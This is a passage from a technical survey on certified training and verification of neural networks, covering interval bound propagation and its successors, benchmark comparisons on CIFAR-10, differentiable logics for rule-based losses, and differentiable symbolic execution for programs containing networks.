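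Also in 2018, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev presented DiffAI, which turns the abstract interpretation of AI2 into differentiable operations. Researchers later used DiffAI as a baseline when training programs that contain neural networks. Sven Gowal and colleagues showed the same year that interval bound propagation (IBP) could train strong classifiers, even though its bounds are the loosest of the common methods.

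IBP describes a box by its centre c and its half-width r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, it computes

new centre = Wc + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| replaces every weight with its absolute value. In the example, x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU is then applied to the two ends. The whole calculation costs roughly as much as running the network twice.

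The half-widths grow with the absolute size of the weights, so lowering the interval loss tends to shrink the weights. The widths also build up from layer to layer, and a full-sized box at the start of training gives bounds too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule with specially chosen initial weights, an extra penalty early in training, and layers that rescale the values passing through the network.

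These networks are easier to verify partly because fewer of their ReLU units can switch between active and inactive, so branch and bound has fewer units to split on. Mao and colleagues sampled points around MNIST images and counted the units that switched. At a radius of 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many of these units as one trained with a strong adversarial method.

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, compromises by using intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores. The bound of −0.5w in the example is of this type, since it uses intervals to find the range of x₁ − x₂ and then a straight line to bound the final score.

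### Why looser bounds can train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) studied why training with intervals often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. It identified two properties of a bound that matter besides tightness, continuity and sensitivity. A continuous bound does not jump when the weights change slightly. A highly sensitive bound reacts strongly to changes in the weights, which makes it harder for gradient descent to find good weights.

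Bounds from DeepPoly, a linear method, can jump as the weights change. For a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, DeepPoly needs a line that stays on or below the ReLU. It chooses either the line 0 or the line z, whichever encloses the smaller area. If z lies between −1 and 1.01, it chooses the line z. If z lies between −1.01 and 1, it chooses the line 0. At z = −1 these lines have heights of −1 and 0, so a tiny change in the weights can move the bound by a whole unit. The gradient gives only the slope at the current weights, so it doesn't show whether a jump is nearby. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

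Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods, but improving one property often made another worse. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which evens out jumps and minor dips. The method has not replaced intervals so far, and Mao and colleagues still regard intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

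The explanation also depends on how training changes the network, because a bound that is loose on an arbitrary network can become fairly tight on one trained to suit it. Mao and colleagues measured tightness by taking the width of the best possible bounds on a local linear approximation of the network and dividing it by the width of the interval bounds. At large radii, certified training raised this ratio considerably. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to zero, so the interval bounds were still very loose. Forcing these bounds to be tight constrains the weights, and at small radii the harm outweighs the benefit if a stronger verifier does the final check.

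Maximilian Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. But the same three researchers proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that intervals can't prove. The results are compatible because the first allows a small slack in the bounds, and for any given slack, a specification can be too strict to prove. Neither result shows that gradient descent will find a suitable network.

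Tighter bounds also have limits. In 2024, Baader and colleagues proved that tighter bounds allow exact analysis of more functions of one input than looser bounds do. But for some simple functions of several inputs, no method that encloses each ReLU separately can exactly analyze any ReLU network that computes them.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since the interval loss overestimates the worst case and the adversarial loss underestimates it, recent methods combine them. SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, computes the interval loss over only a small part of the allowed box. It runs an attack, places a smaller box around the point the attack finds, and shifts that box if necessary to keep it inside the original.

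In the example with w = 1, suppose the attack ends at (1, 0) and the smaller box covers x₁ from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.2. The sum is then at least 0.8 and the difference at most 1, so the interval bound is −0.2. The loss is zero, so w stays at 1 and the network keeps its original behaviour. But the calculation doesn't prove the property, because it covers only a small part of the original box.

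De Palma and colleagues proposed two simpler combinations in 2024. CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss:

CC-IBP = L, computed at the margins (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP.

Here m_adv stands for the margins at the attacked image, m_IBP for their interval lower bounds, and α for a number between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP mixes the losses:

MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.

Both losses reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to pure interval training at α = 1. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if increasing one parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss without decreasing its value.

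In the two-class example, the attacked margin was 0.8 and the interval bound was −1. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP uses a margin of −0.1 and gives a loss of 0.74, while MTL-IBP gives 0.84. Both are above the true worst-case loss of 0.47. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP gives 0.38, which is below the true value, so the loss is no longer a sound upper bound.

In practice α is often that small. De Palma uses 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, though 0.5 for both at 8/255. Researchers accept unsound training losses because a sound verifier checks the finished network. A poor loss can lower the number of proofs, but it can't cause a false proof.

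These methods rely heavily on strong verifiers. For an MTL-IBP network trained at 2/255, fast linear bounds alone certify 51.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while branch and bound certifies 63.24%.

### Accuracy and certifiability

Researchers report two main figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the answer stays correct for every input in the box.

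The table gives both for CIFAR-10. For comparison, ordinary training of the same seven-layer network reaches a standard accuracy of 91.27%. Rows marked "history" repeat figures published from 2020 to 2024. The 2026 figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They found several good settings for each method, and the table shows one per radius. CC-Dist comes from De Palma, and AD-CERT from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

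| Method | Year of figures | Radius 2/255, standard / certified (%) | Radius 8/255, standard / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 2024, history | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 |
| IBP | 2021, history | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| IBP | 2026 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2020, history | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2026 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
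| SABR | 2023, history | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| SABR | 2026 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 2024, history | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 2026 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 2022, history | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

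Certified training greatly reduces standard accuracy. At 2/255, the certified methods score about ten points or more below ordinary training. At 8/255, they misclassify nearly half of the unaltered images. From 2021 to 2026, certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose by about 12 points at 2/255, but only from 34.97% to 35.84% at 8/255.

Some of the apparent progress came from uneven comparisons. Papers often copied published results for older methods instead of rerunning the methods, although the verifiers, time limits and amount of tuning differed. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one library, tuned them all, and corrected errors in how earlier code computed batch-normalization statistics. Older methods improved the most. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP's published certified error was about 8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best newer methods, and after retuning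 the gap was about 2.5%.

The retuned networks also tended to fail on the same images. At that radius, none of six methods produced a certified answer for 452 of the 10,000 test images. Mao and colleagues would have expected almost no such images if the methods had failed independently. Some images are evidently hard for all of these methods, which may help explain why their scores are so similar.

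### Learning from an uncertified teacher

Adversarially trained networks have much better standard accuracy than certified ones, so De Palma used them as teachers. In CC-Dist, he trains a teacher with PGD, freezes it, and trains a student of the same design with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty. The penalty compares the values that enter the last layer of each network. Each of the student's values is represented by a range that mixes the value at an attacked image with its interval bounds. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of that range.

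At 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy over six runs from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. It did little harm that the teacher could rarely be certified itself. At 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 test images for a student and 1.2% for its teacher.

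AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds an ordinary IBP loss that doesn't involve the teacher. When they reran CC-Dist in their own set-up with the same teacher, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. That gap is much wider than the one in the two methods' published results, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist, including its teacher, might narrow it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AD-CERT is the better method, but it suggests that CC-Dist depends on a well-chosen teacher.

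### Comparing whole trade-offs

A single pair of accuracies can mislead, because most methods have settings that trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of results where it can't raise one accuracy without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search of 300 trials that tuned both general settings, such as the learning rate, and method-specific ones.

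The search found better settings for the older methods, which improved considerably. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a standard accuracy of 76.33% and a certified accuracy of 60.94%, up from 71.52% and 53.97% in earlier published results. SABR and MTL-IBP still did better than the older methods at this radius, and the search improved their settings too. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, with modest differences between them. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent advances are smaller than earlier papers claimed and that progress at larger radii has stalled.

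With careful tuning and no teacher, SABR reached 81.96% and 64.11% at 2/255, very close to CC-Dist's 81.59% and 64.43%. The comparison is rough, because SABR's figures come from a single run picked by a search and CC-Dist's are averages over six runs. Still, it is unclear how much of the improvement from distillation requires a teacher. Kaulen and colleagues also treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds half a point, because repeated runs varied by up to that much. By that standard, AD-CERT's lead over the best earlier ReLU results at 8/255 is not significant.

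Nearly all of these figures probably overstate what the same methods would achieve on new images, because researchers in this area commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, they got worse results in almost every case, though part of the drop may be due to having a fifth fewer training images. Tuning on the test images doesn't invalidate the proofs for those images.

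### Alternatives to bounding a ReLU network

Lipschitz networks limit how fast their outputs can change. If changing every pixel value by at most ε can change each score by at most ε, a margin can fall by at most 2ε, so any image with margins above 2ε is certified without a search. SortNet, which is built this way, has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 8/255. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p > 0.5, the answer can't change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is about 0.64. This is the straight-line distance between images, so it limits the total change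 rather than the change to each pixel. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for large networks. But p is estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies only to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the network.

### What the proof covers

After training, a verifier checks the network on one image at a time. AD-CERT's 65.08% at 2/255 means the verifier completed about 6,500 separate proofs, each covering the box around one of the 10,000 test images.

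A new image has no proof until someone runs the verifier on it. Even then, the correct class is usually unknown, so the verifier can show only that the network gives the same answer throughout the box, and that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy estimates how often such checks will succeed on similar images, and like any test score it can be too optimistic.

The value of a sound training loss can sometimes prove that a network satisfies a property. If the interval cross-entropy for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), every margin bound is positive and the image is certified. *ART: Abstraction Refinement-Guided Training for Provably Correct Neural Networks*, by Xuankang Lin and colleagues (2020), applies this idea to a property of a whole input region. ART divides the region into pieces, over-approximates the network's outputs on each piece, and measures how far each over-approximation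 extends beyond the permitted outputs. If the total is zero, the network satisfies the property everywhere in the region.

During training, ART alternates between adjusting the weights and splitting the pieces with the largest loss. Splitting can make weight changes unnecessary. In the example with w = 1, ART can split the range of x₁ at 0.5. In the lower half, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5, so the interval lower bound on y is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. In the upper half, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so the bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both halves satisfy the property, so the loss is zero and the network keeps its original weights.

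Lin and colleagues tested ART on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs. Halving the range of each input once divides the input space into 32 pieces. Doing the same for the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so ART's approach suits small controllers much better than image classifiers.

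## Can a logical rule be written into the loss?

Certified training has mostly dealt with the robustness of image classifiers, but engineers have rules of many other kinds. For example, a network that reads dice from photographs should never report two opposite faces as visible at once. A differentiable logic is a recipe for turning such a rule into arithmetic. It replaces each comparison with a number and each "and" or "or" with an operation on numbers, and the result measures how far the network is from obeying the rule. Gradient descent can then lower that number along with the ordinary error:

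total loss = λ₁ · (loss on the data) + λ₂ · (loss from the rule).

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the balance between the two parts strongly affects the result and is difficult to tune. In a longer comparison, they used a method that adjusts the balance automatically during training.

A rule usually has to hold for every input in some region, so the software computes the rule's loss at the worst input that an attack such as PGD can find. Unlike a loss built on a verifier's bounds, this loss can be zero even when some input in the region breaks the rule.

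### One rule in three translations

The rule 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10 is short for "5 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 10". An output of 4 breaks it and an output of 7 satisfies it.

DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, computes a penalty that is zero when the rule holds. It translates a ≤ b as max(0, a − b) and "and" as addition. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, work out this rule as

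max(0, 5 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 10),

which is 1 at f(x) = 4 and 0 at f(x) = 7. DL2 translates "or" as multiplication, so the penalty disappears as soon as either side holds. It has no operation for "not" and instead rewrites "not (a ≤ b)" as "b < a".

Fuzzy logics, which are much older, use degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Most have no rule for comparing numbers, so Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, give a ≤ b the truth value

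1 − max(a − b, 0) / (|a| + |b|).

At f(x) = 4, "5 ≤ f(x)" has a truth value of 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, and "f(x) ≤ 10" has a truth value of 1. The whole rule gets 0.89, and 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 can serve as the loss. This measure is relative, so 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 count as equally bad, whereas DL2 gives them penalties of 1 and 1,000.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines a loss for rules about yes-or-no statements instead of measured quantities. The network outputs a probability that each statement is true. The semantic loss is −log of the probability that the rule holds if each statement is independently drawn as true or false with those probabilities. To use it here, a network would need one output for "at least 5" and another for "at most 10". If those outputs were 0.8 and 0.9, the loss would be −log(0.8 × 0.9),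 or about 0.33.

| Translation | Loss at 4 | Loss at 7 | Slope at 4 | Slope at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fuzzy logic (1 − truth) | 0.11 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Semantic loss, if the network is certain of the value | infinite | 0 | not applicable | not applicable |

The slope is the change in the loss per unit of f(x). It is negative when f(x) is 4 because raising the output toward the permitted range lowers the loss.

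Xu and colleagues mainly tested the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. The rule applies to unlabelled images too, so the network can learn from them. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.27%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the logic. When every image had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

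### How the operators affect learning

All the common fuzzy versions of "and" give the same result for 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10, because f(x) can violate only one of the two bounds at a time. They give different results when two parts of a rule fail together. For example, the parts might have truth values a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 or, in DL2, penalties p = 0.6 and q = 0.5.

| Version of "and" | Formula | Value | Slope for first part | Slope for second part |
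|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | ab | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| DL2 | p + q | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

With Gödel's version of "and", gradient descent improves only the worse part. With Łukasiewicz's, the gradient is zero, so neither part improves, although both are false. The product lets gradient descent improve both parts, but its gradients shrink as the truth values fall. Researchers call a version of "and" shadow-lifting if its result improves whenever either part does, as with the product and DL2's sum.

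DL2 and the product break idempotence, the law of ordinary logic that "A and A" means the same as A. Writing "5 ≤ f(x)" twice doubles the DL2 penalty at f(x) = 4 from 1 to 2, and the product turns a truth value of 0.4 into 0.16. Gödel's version is idempotent but isn't shadow-lifting.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation can be idempotent, associative (so that grouping doesn't matter) and shadow-lifting. Suppose an operation has all three properties, and let m be "a and b", where a and b differ. Then "a and m" is "a and a and b", which is m by idempotence. But "m and m" is also m. Replacing a with m doesn't change the result, and since the operation strictly increases in each part, a must equal m. The same argument gives b = m, so a and b are equal, which is a contradiction.

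The semantic loss avoids this conflict by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes that satisfy the rule, instead of combining the values of the rule's parts. Two wordings with the same meaning therefore always have the same loss. For complicated rules, the sum can be very slow to compute.

Some operators can give a false rule a truth value of 1, meaning fully true. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds the truth values of its parts and caps the sum at 1. At f(x) = 4, the two parts of the rule "f(x) ≥ 5 or f(x) ≤ 3" have truth values of 0.89 and 0.86, so the whole rule gets 1 and the loss is zero, although 4 satisfies neither part.

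### Rules about time

STL, the temporal logic for measured quantities, has its own numerical score for how a run fares against a formula, called the robustness value. If the value is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates it. At exactly zero, the run could do either. The value is defined recursively, so a long formula's value is computed from the values of its parts.

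| Formula | STL robustness value |
|---|---|
| s > c | s − c |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A at any sampled time in the window |
| eventually A | the largest value of A at any sampled time in the window |
| A until B | for each sampled time in the window, take the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value up to then; the result is the largest of these |

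Suppose a robot's distance to the nearest obstacle is 3, 1, 2 and 4 metres at four sampled times. For the rule "always more than 0.5 metres", the margins are 2.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the value is the smallest of these, 0.5. For the rule 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10, the same method gives −1 when f(x) = 4 and 2 when f(x) = 7. Unlike DL2, this method gives a higher value to an output well inside the range than to one barely inside it.

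Training can use minus this value as a loss, and reinforcement learning can use the value as a reward. But the minimum depends on a single sample, so the gradient moves only that sample and ignores the others. When two samples tie for the minimum, the gradient isn't defined. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, therefore replace min(a, b) with

−γ ln(e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ)),

where γ is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. For margins of 0.5 and 1.5 with γ = 1, this gives 0.19, and the two samples receive 73% and 27% of the gradient. With γ = 0.1 the result is almost exactly 0.5, but the second sample receives practically nothing.

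Smoothing can also change the sign. Two margins of 0.5 satisfy a rule, but with γ = 1 their smoothed minimum is −0.19.

### Proving that the loss matches the formula

Programmers can easily make mistakes when writing such a loss by hand. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code for an earlier LTL loss was incomplete and differed from its published mathematics. The earlier work also didn't properly handle runs that end. On the last step, for instance, "at the next step, A" must still be judged true or false, even though there is no next step.

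Researchers defined a loss for finite-trace LTL, which is LTL for runs that end, in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of trusted rules. They proved that, without smoothing, the loss is never negative, and that as the smoothing parameter γ shrinks to zero, the loss tends to zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula. They also proved that their formula for the gradient is correct. Isabelle then generated the program that computes the loss and its gradient, so nobody had to translate the mathematics by hand. The proofs don't cover the program's rounding errors, because they assume exact real numbers.

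GradSTL does the same for STL, including runs with unevenly spaced samples. As the calculation moves from one sample to the next, it subtracts the elapsed time from the formula's time window. In the case study, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient and return to its dock. It must spend five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside, obey a speed limit and avoid the furniture. After 500 optimisation steps, the path satisfied the formula. The experiment optimised the points of the path directly and didn't train a neural network.

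In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues used another theorem prover, Coq, to check properties of differentiable logics. All of these proofs rule out errors in translating the formula into a loss function, but they don't show that training will find a network that obeys the formula.

### What a low loss leaves open

One of the finite-trace experiments shows how a run can satisfy a formula in an unwanted way. Chevallier and colleagues optimised a path of 50 points from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that had to avoid a disc of radius 0.1. Without a speed limit, the path crossed the disc in a single step, so no point lay inside it and the loss was zero.

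Limits on speed and acceleration produced a wide arc around the disc. But at the speed limit of 0.15 per step, two neighbouring points can lie outside the disc while the line between them cuts through its edge. Requiring each point to stay at least 0.125 from the centre would prevent this, because the line could then come no closer than √(0.125² − 0.075²) = 0.1.

In a second set of experiments, a network learned to imitate a demonstrated path of 100 points while avoiding a disc of the same size. With γ = 0.005, the rule's final loss was 0.0263. A path that stayed well clear of the disc would have a loss of about 0.005 × ln 100 = 0.023 from smoothing alone, and moving one point 0.01 inside the disc would add less than 0.001. One therefore can't tell from the loss whether the path obeys the rule. Chevallier and colleagues judged from plots that most of their trained paths did, and attributed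 slight violations to the competing goal of imitation.

Flinkow and Monahan give much the same summary of earlier comparisons for networks that must obey a rule on a whole region of inputs. Training with any of the logics made networks satisfy the rules far more often in tests but did not provide strong formal guarantees. In one case, a controller had to pitch a drone up whenever it was close above its planned path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. After ordinary training, the controller never obeyed this rule in the tests. After training with DL2, it obeyed the rule on every test input and in 95.31% of cases under attack, but its typical prediction error more than tripled.

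### One specification for training and proof

Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks, can compile one specification into a loss, queries for a verifier such as Marabou, and a form that theorem provers can use. Engineers who write the loss and the queries separately might end up with two versions of the rule that don't match. If verification fails, the engineer retrains the network on the same specification and verifies it again.

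*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) used Vehicle and Marabou to check networks trained with seven differentiable logics. The table shows some of the results, as average percentages over five training runs. "Passed attack" is the share of test images for which the attack found no violation. Marabou checked a random subset of the test images, with 30 seconds for each, and "undecided" is the share of these it could neither prove nor refute. QLL is the new logic described below.

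| Rule | Training | Passed attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits keep their class | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | DL2 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | QLL | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing never scores below footwear, or the reverse | Ordinary | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite dice faces | Ordinary | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
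| | DL2 | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | QLL | 51.5 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

In the Gödel result for MNIST, the attack found no violation for 94.7% of the images, but Marabou found one for almost every image it checked. This is probably because the attack follows the slope of the rule's loss, which is zero wherever the rule holds. In the running example, the slope is zero at f(x) = 7, so it can't guide the attack toward an input that lowers the output to 4. Training has the same problem because it relies on attacks to find the inputs it should correct.

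### Quantitative linear logic

Quantitative linear logic (QLL) keeps the slope from vanishing. It translates a ≤ b as a − b without cutting negative values off at zero, so lower numbers are always better. Its "and" is a smooth maximum,

(1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

which approaches the ordinary maximum as p grows. With p = 1, the loss for 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10 is 1.00 at f(x) = 4 and −1.69 at f(x) = 7. The slope at 7 is −0.46, so an attack that tries to raise the loss lowers the output towards 5, the nearer limit.

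QLL is associative and shadow-lifting, so it can't be idempotent. Repeating a condition raises its loss by (ln 2)/p, a small constant when p is large. The idea comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats statements as resources that one can't copy freely.

The gains on MNIST and on clothing are large, although the MNIST result had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. The dice result is much less convincing, because QLL's 14.7% has a standard deviation of about 10 points and ordinary training reached 6.2%. In slides from March 2026, Flinkow and Monahan reported that an early version of the new logic let them verify 100% of dice images at the same radius. The set-ups may differ, but the later average over five runs is better evidence.

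It is also unclear which feature of QLL helps. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues argue that their results support shadow-lifting, but DL2 has that property and did no better than the fuzzy logics in the dice experiment. According to Chevallier and colleagues, the 2024 comparison found that steep gradients matter more. The QLL experiments used small networks and simple rules, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues describe them as purely demonstrative.

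Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss is exactly zero if and only if the network satisfies the rule. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that training almost never reaches exactly zero, and that the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.1 or 0.01. In their logic, each proof has a numerical strength, and they show that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the specification holds. In the running example with p = 1, that degree is 0.37 at f(x) = 4 and 5.4 at f(x) = 7.

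The theorem covers only specifications without a "for every input" condition. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues also have no bound showing that a trained network with a low loss obeys the original rule, so they still need a verifier to prove that it does.

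## What if the network is one part of a larger program?

When a neural network steers a car, the car's safety also depends on the code around the network and on how the car responds to each command. The proofs and training losses described so far mostly leave these out, which is why the factory robot could collide even though its network satisfied its property.

A typical property for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers only a single command, but in flight the system issues a new command every second, the aircraft turns, and the previous command helps determine which of 45 networks runs next.

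Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They started from near-collisions, with two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before each network ran. They also assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found near-collisions, including some in the original, unrounded system. They could prove the rounded version safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

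The same problem arises with congestion controllers, which decide how much data a computer may send before waiting for confirmation. A proof that a controller slows down when delays are long doesn't show that the delays will shrink, because they also depend on the link and other traffic.

### Why branches stop gradient descent

An obvious response is to compute the training loss from the whole program instead of the network alone. But ordinary code contains "if" statements, and these can leave gradient descent with nothing to follow. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, illustrate this with a short program that takes a number x between −5 and 5:

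1. The network computes y from x.
2. If y ≤ 1, the program sets z = x + 10.
3. Otherwise, the program sets z = x − 5.
4. The run is safe if z ≤ 1.

The first branch gives a z between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe. The other gives a z between −10 and 0, which is always safe. The program is therefore safe exactly when the network's output is above 1 for every allowed x. Gradient descent can't use z to find weights that meet this condition, because the weights affect z only through the choice of branch. Within a branch, a small change in the weights doesn't change z, so any loss computed from z has a slope of zero.

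Interval bounds alone don't help. Suppose they show that y lies between −2 and 2, so both branches are possible. DiffAI, the 2018 method that trains on abstract interpretation, has no rule for general "if" statements. Yang and Chaudhuri added the standard one to make a baseline they called DiffAI+. It analyses both branches and covers the two results with a single interval, which here runs from −10 to 15. As long as both branches stay possible, neither end depends on the weights, so the slope is still zero.

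Another remedy is to smooth the program. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) approximates the program's average output under Gaussian noise, which turns a jump between branches into a slope. This makes the program easier to optimise, but its worst-case output can still be bad even when the average is good.

### Differentiable Symbolic Execution

Yang and Chaudhuri's method, Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE), keeps the branches separate. Symbolic execution runs a program on sets of values and follows each path through the code separately. There may be too many paths to follow them all, so DSE samples them at random. At each branch, it takes each side with a probability equal to the share of the current range that leads there. In the example, the range for y has length 4 and the part up to 1 has length 3, so DSE takes the unsafe path with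 probability 0.75 and the safe path with probability 0.25. The program itself is deterministic, and these probabilities are used only for training.

Each path τ has a loss U(τ), which is zero if the path is safe. If a range lies entirely outside the safe set, its loss is 1 plus its distance from that set. On the unsafe path, z is at least 5 and the limit is 1, so the loss is 1 + 4 = 5. If a range lies partly inside the safe set, the loss is the fraction that lies outside. The training loss is the expected value over all paths:

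C = Σ p(τ) U(τ) = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75.

Both the probability p and the loss U can depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

∇C = Σ p(τ) ∇U(τ) + Σ U(τ) ∇p(τ).

To estimate this from samples, DSE needs each sum in the form of an average over paths, weighted by p. The sum with ∇U already has that form. The other sum can be rewritten, because ∇p = p ∇log p:

∇C = E[∇U(τ)] + E[U(τ) ∇log p(τ)].

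DSE samples some paths, computes both quantities for each, and takes the average. The ∇U term makes unsafe paths less unsafe, and the ∇log p term makes them less likely. The ∇log p term alone is REINFORCE, a classic estimator from reinforcement learning. DSE adds the ∇U term because the loss of a given path can also change with the weights.

In the example, ∇U is zero because the unsafe path has a loss of 5 whatever the weights are. To see what the ∇log p term does, suppose a change in the weights raises all the network's outputs by s, so that y lies between −2 + s and 2 + s. The probability of the unsafe path is then (3 − s)/4. At s = 0 the slope of its logarithm is −1/3, so

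∇C = 0.75 × 5 × (−1/3) = −1.25.

The loss falls as s rises, so gradient descent raises s. Once s is above 3, every output is above 1 and the program is safe.

### Why a low sampled loss is not a proof

Yang and Chaudhuri note that an expected loss of exactly zero would prove the program safe. But DSE only estimates the expected loss from a sample of paths, which can miss an unsafe one. They sampled 50 paths for each starting region. If the only unsafe path has a probability of 0.001, all 50 samples miss it about 95% of the time, and the estimated loss is then zero.

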